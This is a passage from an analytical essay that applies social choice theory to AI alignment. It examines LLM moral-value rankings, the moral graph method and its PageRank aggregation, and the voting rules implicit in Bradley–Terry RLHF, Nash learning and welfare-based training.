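In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models. They used seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, which form 21 pairs. For each pair, a model read descriptions of two violations and chose the worse one. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the descriptions in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer and checked whether each set fitted a ranking. They then averaged each model's 12 sets and ran the same tests again.

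| Test | Separate sets that passed, out of 60 | Models that passed after averaging, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking fits, with at least 50% probability on every pair | 36 | 4 |
| One ranking fits, with at least 90% probability on every pair | 8 | 0 |
| A random mixture of rankings fits | 13 | 4 |

The four models that looked coherent after averaging had similar rankings, all with physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the three models whose separate results allow the most direct comparison, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

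The models chose far more consistently than chance would predict. Coin flips would produce a transitive set of 21 choices only about once in 416 attempts, but 36 of the 60 sets were transitive. Some of the failures may involve near-ties, where a small change in probability reverses a choice. The researchers used models from early 2026 or before, read only the first token of each answer and switched off step-by-step reasoning, so newer models that reason before answering may do better.

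The warning about averages does not depend on which models they tested. Suppose a developer measures how often people choose one value over another in two contexts, then gives the contexts equal weight.

| | Candour over comfort | Comfort over autonomy | Autonomy over candour | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 75% | 65% | 55% | cycle |
| Context 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% | cycle in the opposite direction |
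| Average | 60% | 55% | 35% | candour, comfort, autonomy |

The average gives a clear ranking that holds in neither context. The average alone doesn't show whether these percentages come from groups of people who each have a transitive ranking or from one respondent who wavers.

A developer who finds few cycles in pooled data therefore shouldn't conclude that the participants were coherent or that the contexts agreed. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which human moral judgments were transitive under suitable statistical tests, but people's answers can shift with the order of the questions. The developer could ask some participants to compare all three pairs among the same three values, in one context and in both orders, and look for cycles in each person's answers before pooling them. This check is impossible if each participant compares only unrelated pairs.

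## How does the moral graph, a working proposal, stand up to these results?

Few alignment projects are specific enough to check against the theorems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Klingefjord and colleagues defined values, collected them from 500 people and published the rules for merging them.

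### From an interview to a graph

Moral Graph Elicitation starts with a contentious question that a user might ask a chatbot. In the three questions used in the trial, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried.

Each participant picked one question, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask about a time when the participant or someone they admire had lived by it. It then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide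 them towards their passions. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

The software then looked for duplicates. It merged two cards only if people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things. Later, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well.

GPT-4 grouped values that might be wiser or less wise versions of one another and wrote stories about a person moving from one to the other. In one story, a parent who used to instil discipline comes to see curiosity as a more powerful source of achievement. The software chose three stories for each participant, based on their similarity to the participant's own value, and asked whether the person in each story had become wiser. Participants could answer yes, no or not sure. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an edge marking the new value as wiser than the old one in a stated context, such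 as advising someone in distress.

*OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the same trial, describes a stricter test. The institute rejected an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, if answers were widely scattered, or if the edge would create a loop.

### How PageRank picks a winner

The last step chooses the winning values for each context. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank for this, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages.

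Suppose the context has four values: candour, comfort, autonomy and patience. Participants have accepted candour → comfort and autonomy → candour, and nobody has compared patience with anything. Imagine a walker who moves from value to value. At each step there is an 85% chance (the usual setting) that the walker moves to a value ranked directly above the current one, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise, or if nothing ranks above the current value, the walker jumps to a random value. A value's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

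s(x) = b + 0.85 × Σ s(y)/k(y).

The sum covers every value y directly below x, k(y) is the number of values directly above y, and b is the share that every value receives from random jumps. Comfort and patience each score b, candour scores b + 0.85b = 1.85b, and autonomy scores b + 0.85 × 1.85b ≈ 2.57b. The scores must add up to 100%, so b is about 15.6%.

| Value | Score with the two edges | Score after adding patience → candour |
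|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 40.1% | 27.8% |
| Candour | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Comfort | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Patience | 15.6% | 27.8% |

With two edges, autonomy wins because it inherits candour's score, including the part that came from comfort. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a transitive vote and compare it to filling a unique job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

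The last column shows a serious flaw. Once participants also rank patience above candour, candour divides its score between the two values ranked above it, and each ends up with less than candour itself. Candour now wins only because it lost another comparison, even though nothing ranks above either of the values that beat it. The same thing happens if the 85% is changed to any other setting above zero and below 100%.

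The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the design before the trial, defends passing votes from one value to the next. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, we might count Alice as supporting Carla's value too, because she has endorsed Betty's judgement. The institute considers this especially fair when the graph has no cycles.

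The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Alice read a story about two values and may know nothing about Betty. The votes that place Carla's value above Betty's may also come from other people, since PageRank passes scores along every edge regardless of who supported it.

### What the trial found

Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and their votes produced 100 edges among the 85 values, with one small cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues say that conflicts went unresolved about 4% of the time. The Meaning Alignment Institute instead reports that, of 71 possible edges with enough votes, it dropped two because participants disagreed about the direction.

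About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75% gained respect for the others. The researchers also ran two consultations with 300 people each on Pol.is, the platform behind *Collective Constitutional AI*, and the moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy.

The best-known result is that 89% of participants thought the graph was fair, but the paper describes this figure in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. In an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost endorsed the winning value in their part of the graph over their own. The difference matters for PageRank because approval of neighbouring values supports only single edges, whereas approval of a winner several steps away would be evidence that "wiser than" holds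 along a chain.

The researchers also tested whether the values of people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. They found 60 interviews in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario. A value can also rise because votes place it above a well-connected value, regardless of who proposed it.

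The shortage of cycles is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The 100 edges cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs. If the graph is in one piece, 84 of those edges are needed to connect the 85 values, which leaves only 16 to form closed loops. A loop is a cycle only if all its edges point the same way round.

GPT-4 may also have supplied some of the graph's order. If it ranks values consistently by wisdom, its stories will rarely suggest a cycle, and participants who find them convincing will produce an orderly graph whatever they thought beforehand. The researchers could measure this by also writing each story with the two values reversed and showing the two versions to different people. If majorities approved both, the votes would reflect the writing more than the values.

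### Which requirements survive

The table covers the majority edges before anyone removes a cycle, and the order of values that PageRank derives from them.

| Requirement | Majority edges | PageRank order |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | yes, among those asked | no |
| Groundedness | yes | no |
| Independence | nearly | no |
| Neutrality between edges | yes, for pairs that participants saw | no |
| Anonymity | yes | yes |
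| Always transitive and complete | no | yes, apart from ties |

The majority edges do not quite satisfy independence, because the decision on an edge depends on who said no as well as who said yes. Otherwise they behave like majority rule in Section 1, and the voting rule does not prevent cycles or missing edges.

PageRank produces an order by giving up independence, as the rules in Section 6 do. In the example, a vote about patience and candour changes the order of autonomy and candour. PageRank is also ungrounded, since it places autonomy above comfort although nobody compared them. Ranking values that nobody compared seems reasonable when each person judges three pairs.

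The loss of unanimity is harder to defend. Even if every participant had accepted all three edges in the example, PageRank would have put candour first, against the unanimous view that autonomy and patience are both wiser. The Kemeny rule, ranked pairs and the Borda count never rank two values against a unanimous preference when everyone submits a complete ranking. A developer who wants to keep the rest of the method could run ranked pairs on the same votes, or select the values that have nothing above them. Either would place autonomy and patience above candour, though it would not decide between the two.

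Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges in the one cycle. They write that their process "has no answer" to cycles and suggest separate personalised models or a vote when a cycle appears. PageRank can score a graph with cycles, so they did not have to drop those edges, but doing so avoids passing votes round in a circle.

Ignoring a cycle is an aggregation rule, and it discards more majorities than necessary. In the nine-person example from Section 6, ranked pairs overrules only the narrowest of the three majorities, but ignoring the cycle deletes all three. It can delete even edges that had unanimous support among the people asked. People who oppose an edge but can't outvote its supporters could also remove it by supporting other edges that complete a cycle with it.

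### Does richer information remove the problem?

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that their data may overcome the impasses of social choice theory, because it records which values underlie people's preferences, how those values relate and where they apply. They don't develop the argument, but they quote Amartya Sen, who concluded that Arrow's theorem shows social choice theory's need for "broadening its informational base".

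Sen argued that a rule in Arrow's framework uses each person's ranking of the options, but not how much is at stake for one person compared with another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe keep their rankings from Section 1 but also report how much each value matters, on a scale that means the same for everyone.

| | Candour | Comfort | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 |
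| Chloe | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 13 |

The rankings alone produce a cycle, but the total scores always produce an order. The totals also decide between candour and comfort without using anyone's score for autonomy, and they respect unanimous preferences. This works because the scores, unlike the rankings, make one person's strength of feeling comparable with another's. Whether anyone can measure that is a separate and difficult question.

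The moral graph collects rich information of another kind, but each vote is only yes, no or not sure, with no indication of its strength. A rule must still combine the resulting edges for each context, so the theorems apply. The method turns any set of votes into one result, which is all that aggregation means in the theorems. The institute's 2023 design calls the step that selects the winners an "aggregation function", although Klingefjord and colleagues say that they do not want an "aggregative" mechanism and compare theirs to Wikipedia, where a large group works on a shared document.

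The interviews and contexts can still help, because they change the questions and so how much people disagree. Two people who both say "honesty" may mean different things, and a values card shows the difference. Stating the context can remove other disagreements (Section 7). *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives another reason to keep contexts separate. It proves that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations can violate the weak Pareto principle, a form of unanimity. It compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data.

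The interviews are most valuable when they produce a new option. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's comparisons still form a cycle over candour, comfort and autonomy, but one of them describes kind honesty and all of them consider it wiser than those values. The cycle remains but no longer affects which value comes first, and even the intersection rule would put kind honesty on top. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged a third to be wiser. No theorem guarantees that such a value exists, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't expect one in conflicts where one side can gain only if the other loses.

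### How someone could tilt the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a target that a well-funded outsider could not easily influence. They argue that values cards are hard to fake, because people learn what a value involves only by living by it. As a test, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening answer was, and found that ideological participants felt as well represented by their cards as others did.

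This test measured satisfaction, and the researchers say their claim of robustness covers only well-meaning people, such as those repeating a slogan they haven't thought about. A campaigner could now ask a language model to invent a personal history that fits the desired card. The votes on stories are even less protected, because voting takes only a click.

**Coordinated votes.** The 100 edges received at most 1,500 answers, or no more than 15 each on average. An edge with ten votes for and five against loses its majority if five more people agree to vote no. The institute's stricter test makes it hard to add a false edge, but it also lets even fewer people block a true one.

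Participants could not choose which stories they saw, which makes such a campaign harder. But the software picked stories that resembled each person's own value, so a campaigner could describe a value close to the target and probably see the stories they wanted. An organised group would have struggled to get into the trial because a survey company supplied the participants, but an open consultation would not have that protection.

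**New values.** Each value adds to the score of any value ranked directly above it, so a campaign can promote its favourite by adding weak values beneath it. Web pages can similarly gain rank through links from pages created for that purpose. In the two-edge example, patience starts with a score of b. Suppose campaigners add "hurry the person along" and "end the conversation quickly", and participants sensibly rank patience above both. Patience now scores b + 0.85 × 2b = 2.7b, which beats autonomy's 2.57b, even though every vote was honest and nobody compared patience with autonomy. Merging duplicates wouldn't stop this, because the two new values can differ from each other and from all existing values.

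**Strategic defeats.** Someone who wants candour to win can sometimes help it by voting against it. In the example, a false vote that patience is wiser than candour could complete the majority that ranks candour above autonomy. The voter would need to know the rest of the graph to spot this opportunity, but a public consultation might publish the graph while voting is still open.

Before voting, participants read a story written by GPT-4 that made a case for one answer. GPT-4 had been told to find what two values have in common, explain what the person in the story had learned, and make the change from one value to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to model bias and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real stories from users' conversations instead.

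Whoever writes the instructions for GPT-4 also decides which comparisons people can make. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so any method must select a tiny subset, and that selecting well already requires a theory of what values are. The moral graph leaves this selection largely to a language model. A developer could limit the model's influence by assigning some pairs at random.

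The interview can distort people's views too. One participant in the published transcripts opposed abortion on Christian grounds and received a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that the chatbot should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant objected several times that this would mean encouraging false religions. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, and the participant accepted it "only with fellow Christians". That limit does not appear on the card, and the graph was meant to guide one model for everyone.

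### What has happened since the trial

In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to build a graph covering 100 questions, with participants from around the world, and train a model on it. According to the 2024 paper, the team was already training a model on a larger graph. The institute describes this larger graph as "synthetic" on its *Research Applications* page. Klingefjord raised $5,550 for *Wise AI* to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open-source model.

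The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model trained on computer-generated conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. The institute used a series of prompts to have a language model identify what deserved attention in each situation. The trained model marks which parts of its answers were inspired by a particular value, which makes the answers easier to audit. The model shows that values in this format can guide training, but it doesn't test the moral graph as a way of combining people's views, because nobody voted on the values. Smart and colleagues criticise alignment research more generally for replacing people with synthetic data.

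Edelman and colleagues returned to the moral graph in December 2025, but they used the original trial as their example and reported no new votes. They list two open questions: whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations, and what formal guarantees a democratic method of combining values can offer. They also suggest that moral graphs might one day guide AI agents that represent the public and negotiate with companies in real time. This would give those companies a strong reason to influence the graph.

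No larger graph built from human votes seems to have appeared by late 2026. But the institute published the data from the first graph, so other researchers can replace PageRank with ranked pairs, or add a few weak values, and see how many winners change.

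## What voting rule does training on pooled comparisons amount to?

Most developers who train on human feedback ask raters which of two answers is better, pool the choices and fit one score to each answer, without building a graph of values. As Section 1 noted, this settles disagreements by a voting rule that the developer hasn't consciously chosen. That rule is usually close to the Borda count, but the result also depends on which answers the raters see and how the score is computed.

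### From choices to scores

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y a score r(y) and assumes that a rater prefers y to z with probability

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. The developer finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In practice, a neural network called the reward model computes each score from the answer's text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

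The model assumes that all raters share the same scores and that their choices differ only by chance. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the fit doesn't show whether everyone slightly prefers A or whether 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

### Why the result resembles a Borda count

Suppose three of five people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But if all five people judge every pair, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B comes first.

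| Pair | Actual share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, but each answer's average is right. For example, A wins 60% of its comparisons in both columns. The averages always match at the best fit. Raising an answer's score slightly changes the total error in proportion to its predicted wins minus its actual wins, so that difference must be zero there. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived this in 1929, in work on tournament results.

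An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so if raters see all pairs equally often, the scores rank the answers by their actual number of wins, as the Borda count does. B has seven wins, A has six and C has two. Halpern and colleagues prove this in general for a reward model that can score each answer separately.

Two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B is arguably the better compromise. Critics usually object that the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

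Further training can greatly magnify a small lead. In the idealised case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(s·r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and s measures how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, after this training it gives B about 1.4 times as often as A when s is 1, and about 21 times as often when s is 10.

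### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

B leads only because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer never shows raters B and C together, A comes first and the other two tie.

The same thing can happen without any deliberate choice. Developers often sample the answers for comparison from a language model, which produces some answers more often than others. If they draw both answers in each pair independently, B replaces A in first place once C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. Adding near-copies of C can therefore make B win, even if nobody's opinion changes.

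In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes on language models. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which may affect the ranking.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Answer A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

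### One score cannot represent a cycle

As Section 1 explained, no set of scores can match a cycle. Suppose raters compare three answers, one expressing candour, one comfort and one autonomy, and hold Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings from that section. Each majority in the cycle is then two-thirds. Scores could predict these shares only if each answer scored about 0.69 points more than the next, all the way round the cycle, which is impossible.

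The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the raters had no preference.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this problem from another source of error. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes the score from that. Two answers with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's error and the lowest possible error is exactly

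embedding loss + agreement cost.

Embedding loss is the error from treating different answers as identical. Agreement cost is the error that remains because no single score fits the preferences among the answers the representation distinguishes. In the cycle, suppose the representation can't distinguish the candour answer from the autonomy answer. One beats comfort and the other loses to it by the same margin, so on average they tie with comfort, and all the error is embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three answers, the best fit is still a three-way tie, but all the error is now agreement cost.

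Dong and colleagues assume that each rater's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that rater's own utilities, that a richer representation keeps every distinction a simpler one makes, and that score differences are bounded. Under these assumptions, their lower bound on embedding loss can only fall as the representation becomes richer, but the cycles it reveals can raise the agreement cost. In experiments on artificial data and on people's joke and sushi preferences, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

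They conclude that a representation can be too rich. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a score that can ignore the extra detail can always match the best fit of a simpler representation. The higher error at greater levels of detail presumably comes from imperfect fitting or limits on the score. Their decomposition still shows why a better network can't remove all the error. Once the representation distinguishes all the answers, the remaining error comes entirely from conflict among the raters.

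### How likely are cycles?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under a random model of preferences, the probability of a cycle somewhere in the data approaches 100% exponentially fast. A long list of answers can have this effect. For example, if a large group of people rank answers at random, any three answers form a majority cycle about 8.8% of the time. A list of 85 answers contains 28 trios that share no answers, so the chance of at least one cycle is over 92%.

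Real opinions aren't random, so this calculation probably overstates the risk. In the deliberative polls from Section 7, each of the thirteen issues had an option that no other option beat. A cycle among unpopular answers also matters much less than one among the leading answers, because training pushes the chatbot towards the top-ranked answers.

### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

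A reward model that can set each answer's score independently never reverses a unanimous preference. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, which can make them reverse a unanimous preference even when nobody's preferences are cyclic.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its known features. Suppose two raters care only about candour, one cares only about warmth, and all three compare every pair of these four answers.

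| Answer | Candour | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 51 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 0.87 |

All three raters prefer answer 2 to answer 1 because it is both more candid and warmer, but it gets a lower score. The best fit gives candour a weight of only 0.001 and warmth a weight of −0.019, although no rater dislikes warmth. Raters split two to one on every other pair, and the scores fit those splits best if they rise by fairly even steps from answer 1 to answer 3 and from answer 3 to answer 4. Warmth falls by 20 at each step, whereas candour rises by 20 and then by 60. A negative weight on warmth therefore fits the majority's choices better than a positive weight on candour, and the single comparison between answers 1 and 2 has too little influence on the fit to correct this.

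Ge and colleagues assume that every rater's own ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the features, and that the developer sees the complete rankings. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit and a broad class of similar methods can violate two requirements:

- Pareto optimality, which is Section 1's unanimity requirement applied to the reward's ranking.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking that some weighted sum can produce, the reward must produce that ranking.

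The class covers methods that minimise a convex penalty for disagreeing with raters and meet some mild further conditions. The example violates both requirements, because a reward that counted only candour would match the majority on every pair.

Counting only the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind can still violate a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that wins the most majority contests, among those that a weighted sum could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both requirements and is quick to compute, but the developer needs to know which answer the majority prefers in every pair.

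In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy investigate whether developers can keep the usual training method and still respect unanimity. They treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters, because a few principles are more likely to agree than many human raters.

A more flexible reward isn't guaranteed to meet both requirements. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters stay within suitable limits. Two features and three voters are enough for these failures. But the counterexamples become more elaborate as the reward becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree ten, they use 112 carefully placed answers. The proofs don't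 show that such failures are common.

Better data can help. If two answers differ in their features, the differences have a direction (such as more candour and less warmth) and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted-sum reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs outside the training data, if three conditions hold:

- The comparisons cover all directions evenly.
- They all have the same length.
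- At least two voters want different things.

In the example with four answers, nearly every comparison trades warmth for candour, so the data provide little evidence about answers that improve on both. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may need new comparisons to cover all directions.

Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. If 51% of voters want one thing and 49% want another, a compromise may be better than majority consistency, which requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, so that a small shift in opinion would reverse it.

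Another approach accepts some violations but tries to reduce their number. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for weighted-sum rewards that violates the two requirements less often than the Bradley–Terry fit. The algorithm also works when comparisons are incomplete or contain cycles.

### Answering by lottery

A developer can avoid breaking a cycle arbitrarily by letting the chatbot choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that, for any alternative, at least as many people on average prefer the lottery's answer as prefer the alternative.

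In Section 6's nine-person example, candour beats comfort by 6 to 3, comfort beats autonomy by 7 to 2, and autonomy beats candour by 5 to 4. The maximal lottery puts candour first with probability 5/9, autonomy with probability 3/9 and comfort with probability 1/9. Always putting comfort first has no advantage over this lottery. Comfort would lose to candour by three votes with probability 5/9 and beat autonomy by five votes with probability 3/9, so its average margin is zero. The same is true of always putting candour first or always putting autonomy first.

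If one answer beats every other answer by majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the five-person example, the lottery therefore returns A, unlike the Bradley–Terry fit. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the other answers' chances, though Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

Gaining support can lower an option's chance of winning the lottery. Suppose nine raters judge each pair separately, with the same results as before, except that one more rater chooses candour over comfort. Candour's chance of coming first falls from 56% to 45%. The lottery sets the chances of candour and autonomy so that candour's wins over comfort balance autonomy's losses to comfort. Candour now beats comfort by five votes instead of three, the same margin by which comfort beats autonomy, so candour and autonomy get equal chances. The drop in candour's chance violates monotonicity,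 one of the requirements in Section 1.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole chatbot. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without scoring either answer. The chatbot then plays a game against versions of itself, where each side tries to produce the answer that more people prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. For a single prompt, and without a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

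*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when some answer beats every other by majority, even if majority preferences among the other answers form a cycle. If kind honesty beats candour, comfort and autonomy, as Section 8 imagined, the chatbot always gives the kind and honest answer.

Under a lottery, two users in the same situation may get different advice, and one user may get different advice by asking twice. This seems acceptable when the answers differ mainly in tone, and it gives minority views some influence. It is harder to defend when one user is warned of a danger and another isn't, because the developer can't give either a reason for the difference. The developer also has to let the chatbot answer at random, because always using its most likely answer would put candour first every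 time and remove the lottery's guarantee.

### How much welfare can be lost

These methods can also be judged by how much people benefit from the answers. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted chatbot could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the achievable average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each rater chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by a number β. A high β means raters nearly always choose the answer they like better.

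Some loss is unavoidable because choices reveal little about how strongly people feel. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer X and nothing from Y, while the other 80% get 0.1 from Y and nothing from X. The minority picks X almost every time, but the majority's preference for Y is so weak that it often picks X too, so each answer wins about half the comparisons. Yet X gives an average utility of 0.20 and Y only 0.08. The data would look the same if X and Y swapped roles, so no method can identify the better answer from these comparisons.

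Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. If the chatbot may move as far as it likes from its original behaviour, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the same expression.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
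|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true worst case for RLHF may be lower than this limit, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

RLHF can do much worse when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behaviour, as it does in practice. Suppose raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the original chatbot almost never gives. The fit then depends mostly on the comparisons with c and may put a and b in the wrong order. The chatbot can't change enough to give c often, so it mostly gives a or b, and a wrong order favours the worse of the two. Gölz and colleagues construct cases like this where the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the developer selects the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion can be unlimited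 even for a fixed β. Nash learning keeps the bound in the table in all these cases.

This is a strong argument for Nash learning, but it concerns worst cases. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original chatbot tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

Developers can also reduce the loss by asking for more information. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to learn how preferences vary across the population, but one is not. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

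### Adding up the effects on people

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose choosing a chatbot directly by its effects on people's welfare. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the developer knows roughly which choices the chatbot will face.

For a choice z between two answers, let α_z be the difference between their features. A chatbot with parameters θ picks the first answer with probability σ(α_z·θ), where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. Its impact is the average

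ψ(θ) = E[α_z(σ(α_z·θ) − ½)],

which measures how much more of each feature it delivers than a chatbot that picks at random. If person n's weights are θₙ, that person's welfare is simply θₙ·ψ. For example, suppose a chatbot delivers 3 more units of candour and 1 unit less of warmth than random choice. Ana, with weights of 2 for candour and 1 for warmth, gains 5. Ben, with weights of 1 and 4, loses 1.

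Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the impact with the highest total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The developer can also add limits, such as a rule that nobody may end up worse off than under random choice, which would rule out the impact that harms Ben.

In the same framework, if training and use involve the same mix of choices, the model fitted in RLHF has the same average impact as one that picks a random rater for each choice and copies their decision. This fits the five-person example, where the scores mispredicted every pair but matched each answer's overall win rate. The chatbot favours the Borda winner only when the developer trains it to favour the highest score.

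Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their approach on four datasets, including one in which 2,387 people compared chatbot answers. On that dataset, both RLHF and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented larger losses, but raising the minimum lowered average welfare.

Adding up welfare requires a common scale for different people's utilities, a problem Section 8 left open. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to justify using a weighted sum, but it doesn't show how to find that scale. In their experiments, they estimate each person's utilities from that person's choices with a Bradley–Terry model, so people who choose more consistently appear to care more. Suppose Ana chooses candour over comfort 95% of the time, while Ben and Chloe each choose comfort 75% of the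 time. Ana's estimated utility gap is 2.9 and theirs are 1.1 each, so candour wins by 2.9 to 2.2. That result is reasonable if Ana has more at stake, but Ben and Chloe may have chosen less consistently just because they were tired.

The developer could rescale everyone's utilities to the same range, but that would treat people with little at stake as if they had as much at stake as everyone else. A guarantee that nobody does worse than under random choice doesn't require rescaling, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change whether that person gains or loses. But many impacts may meet this guarantee, and choosing the one with the highest total welfare again requires comparing one person's gains with another's.

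## What does it cost to protect such training from strategic raters?

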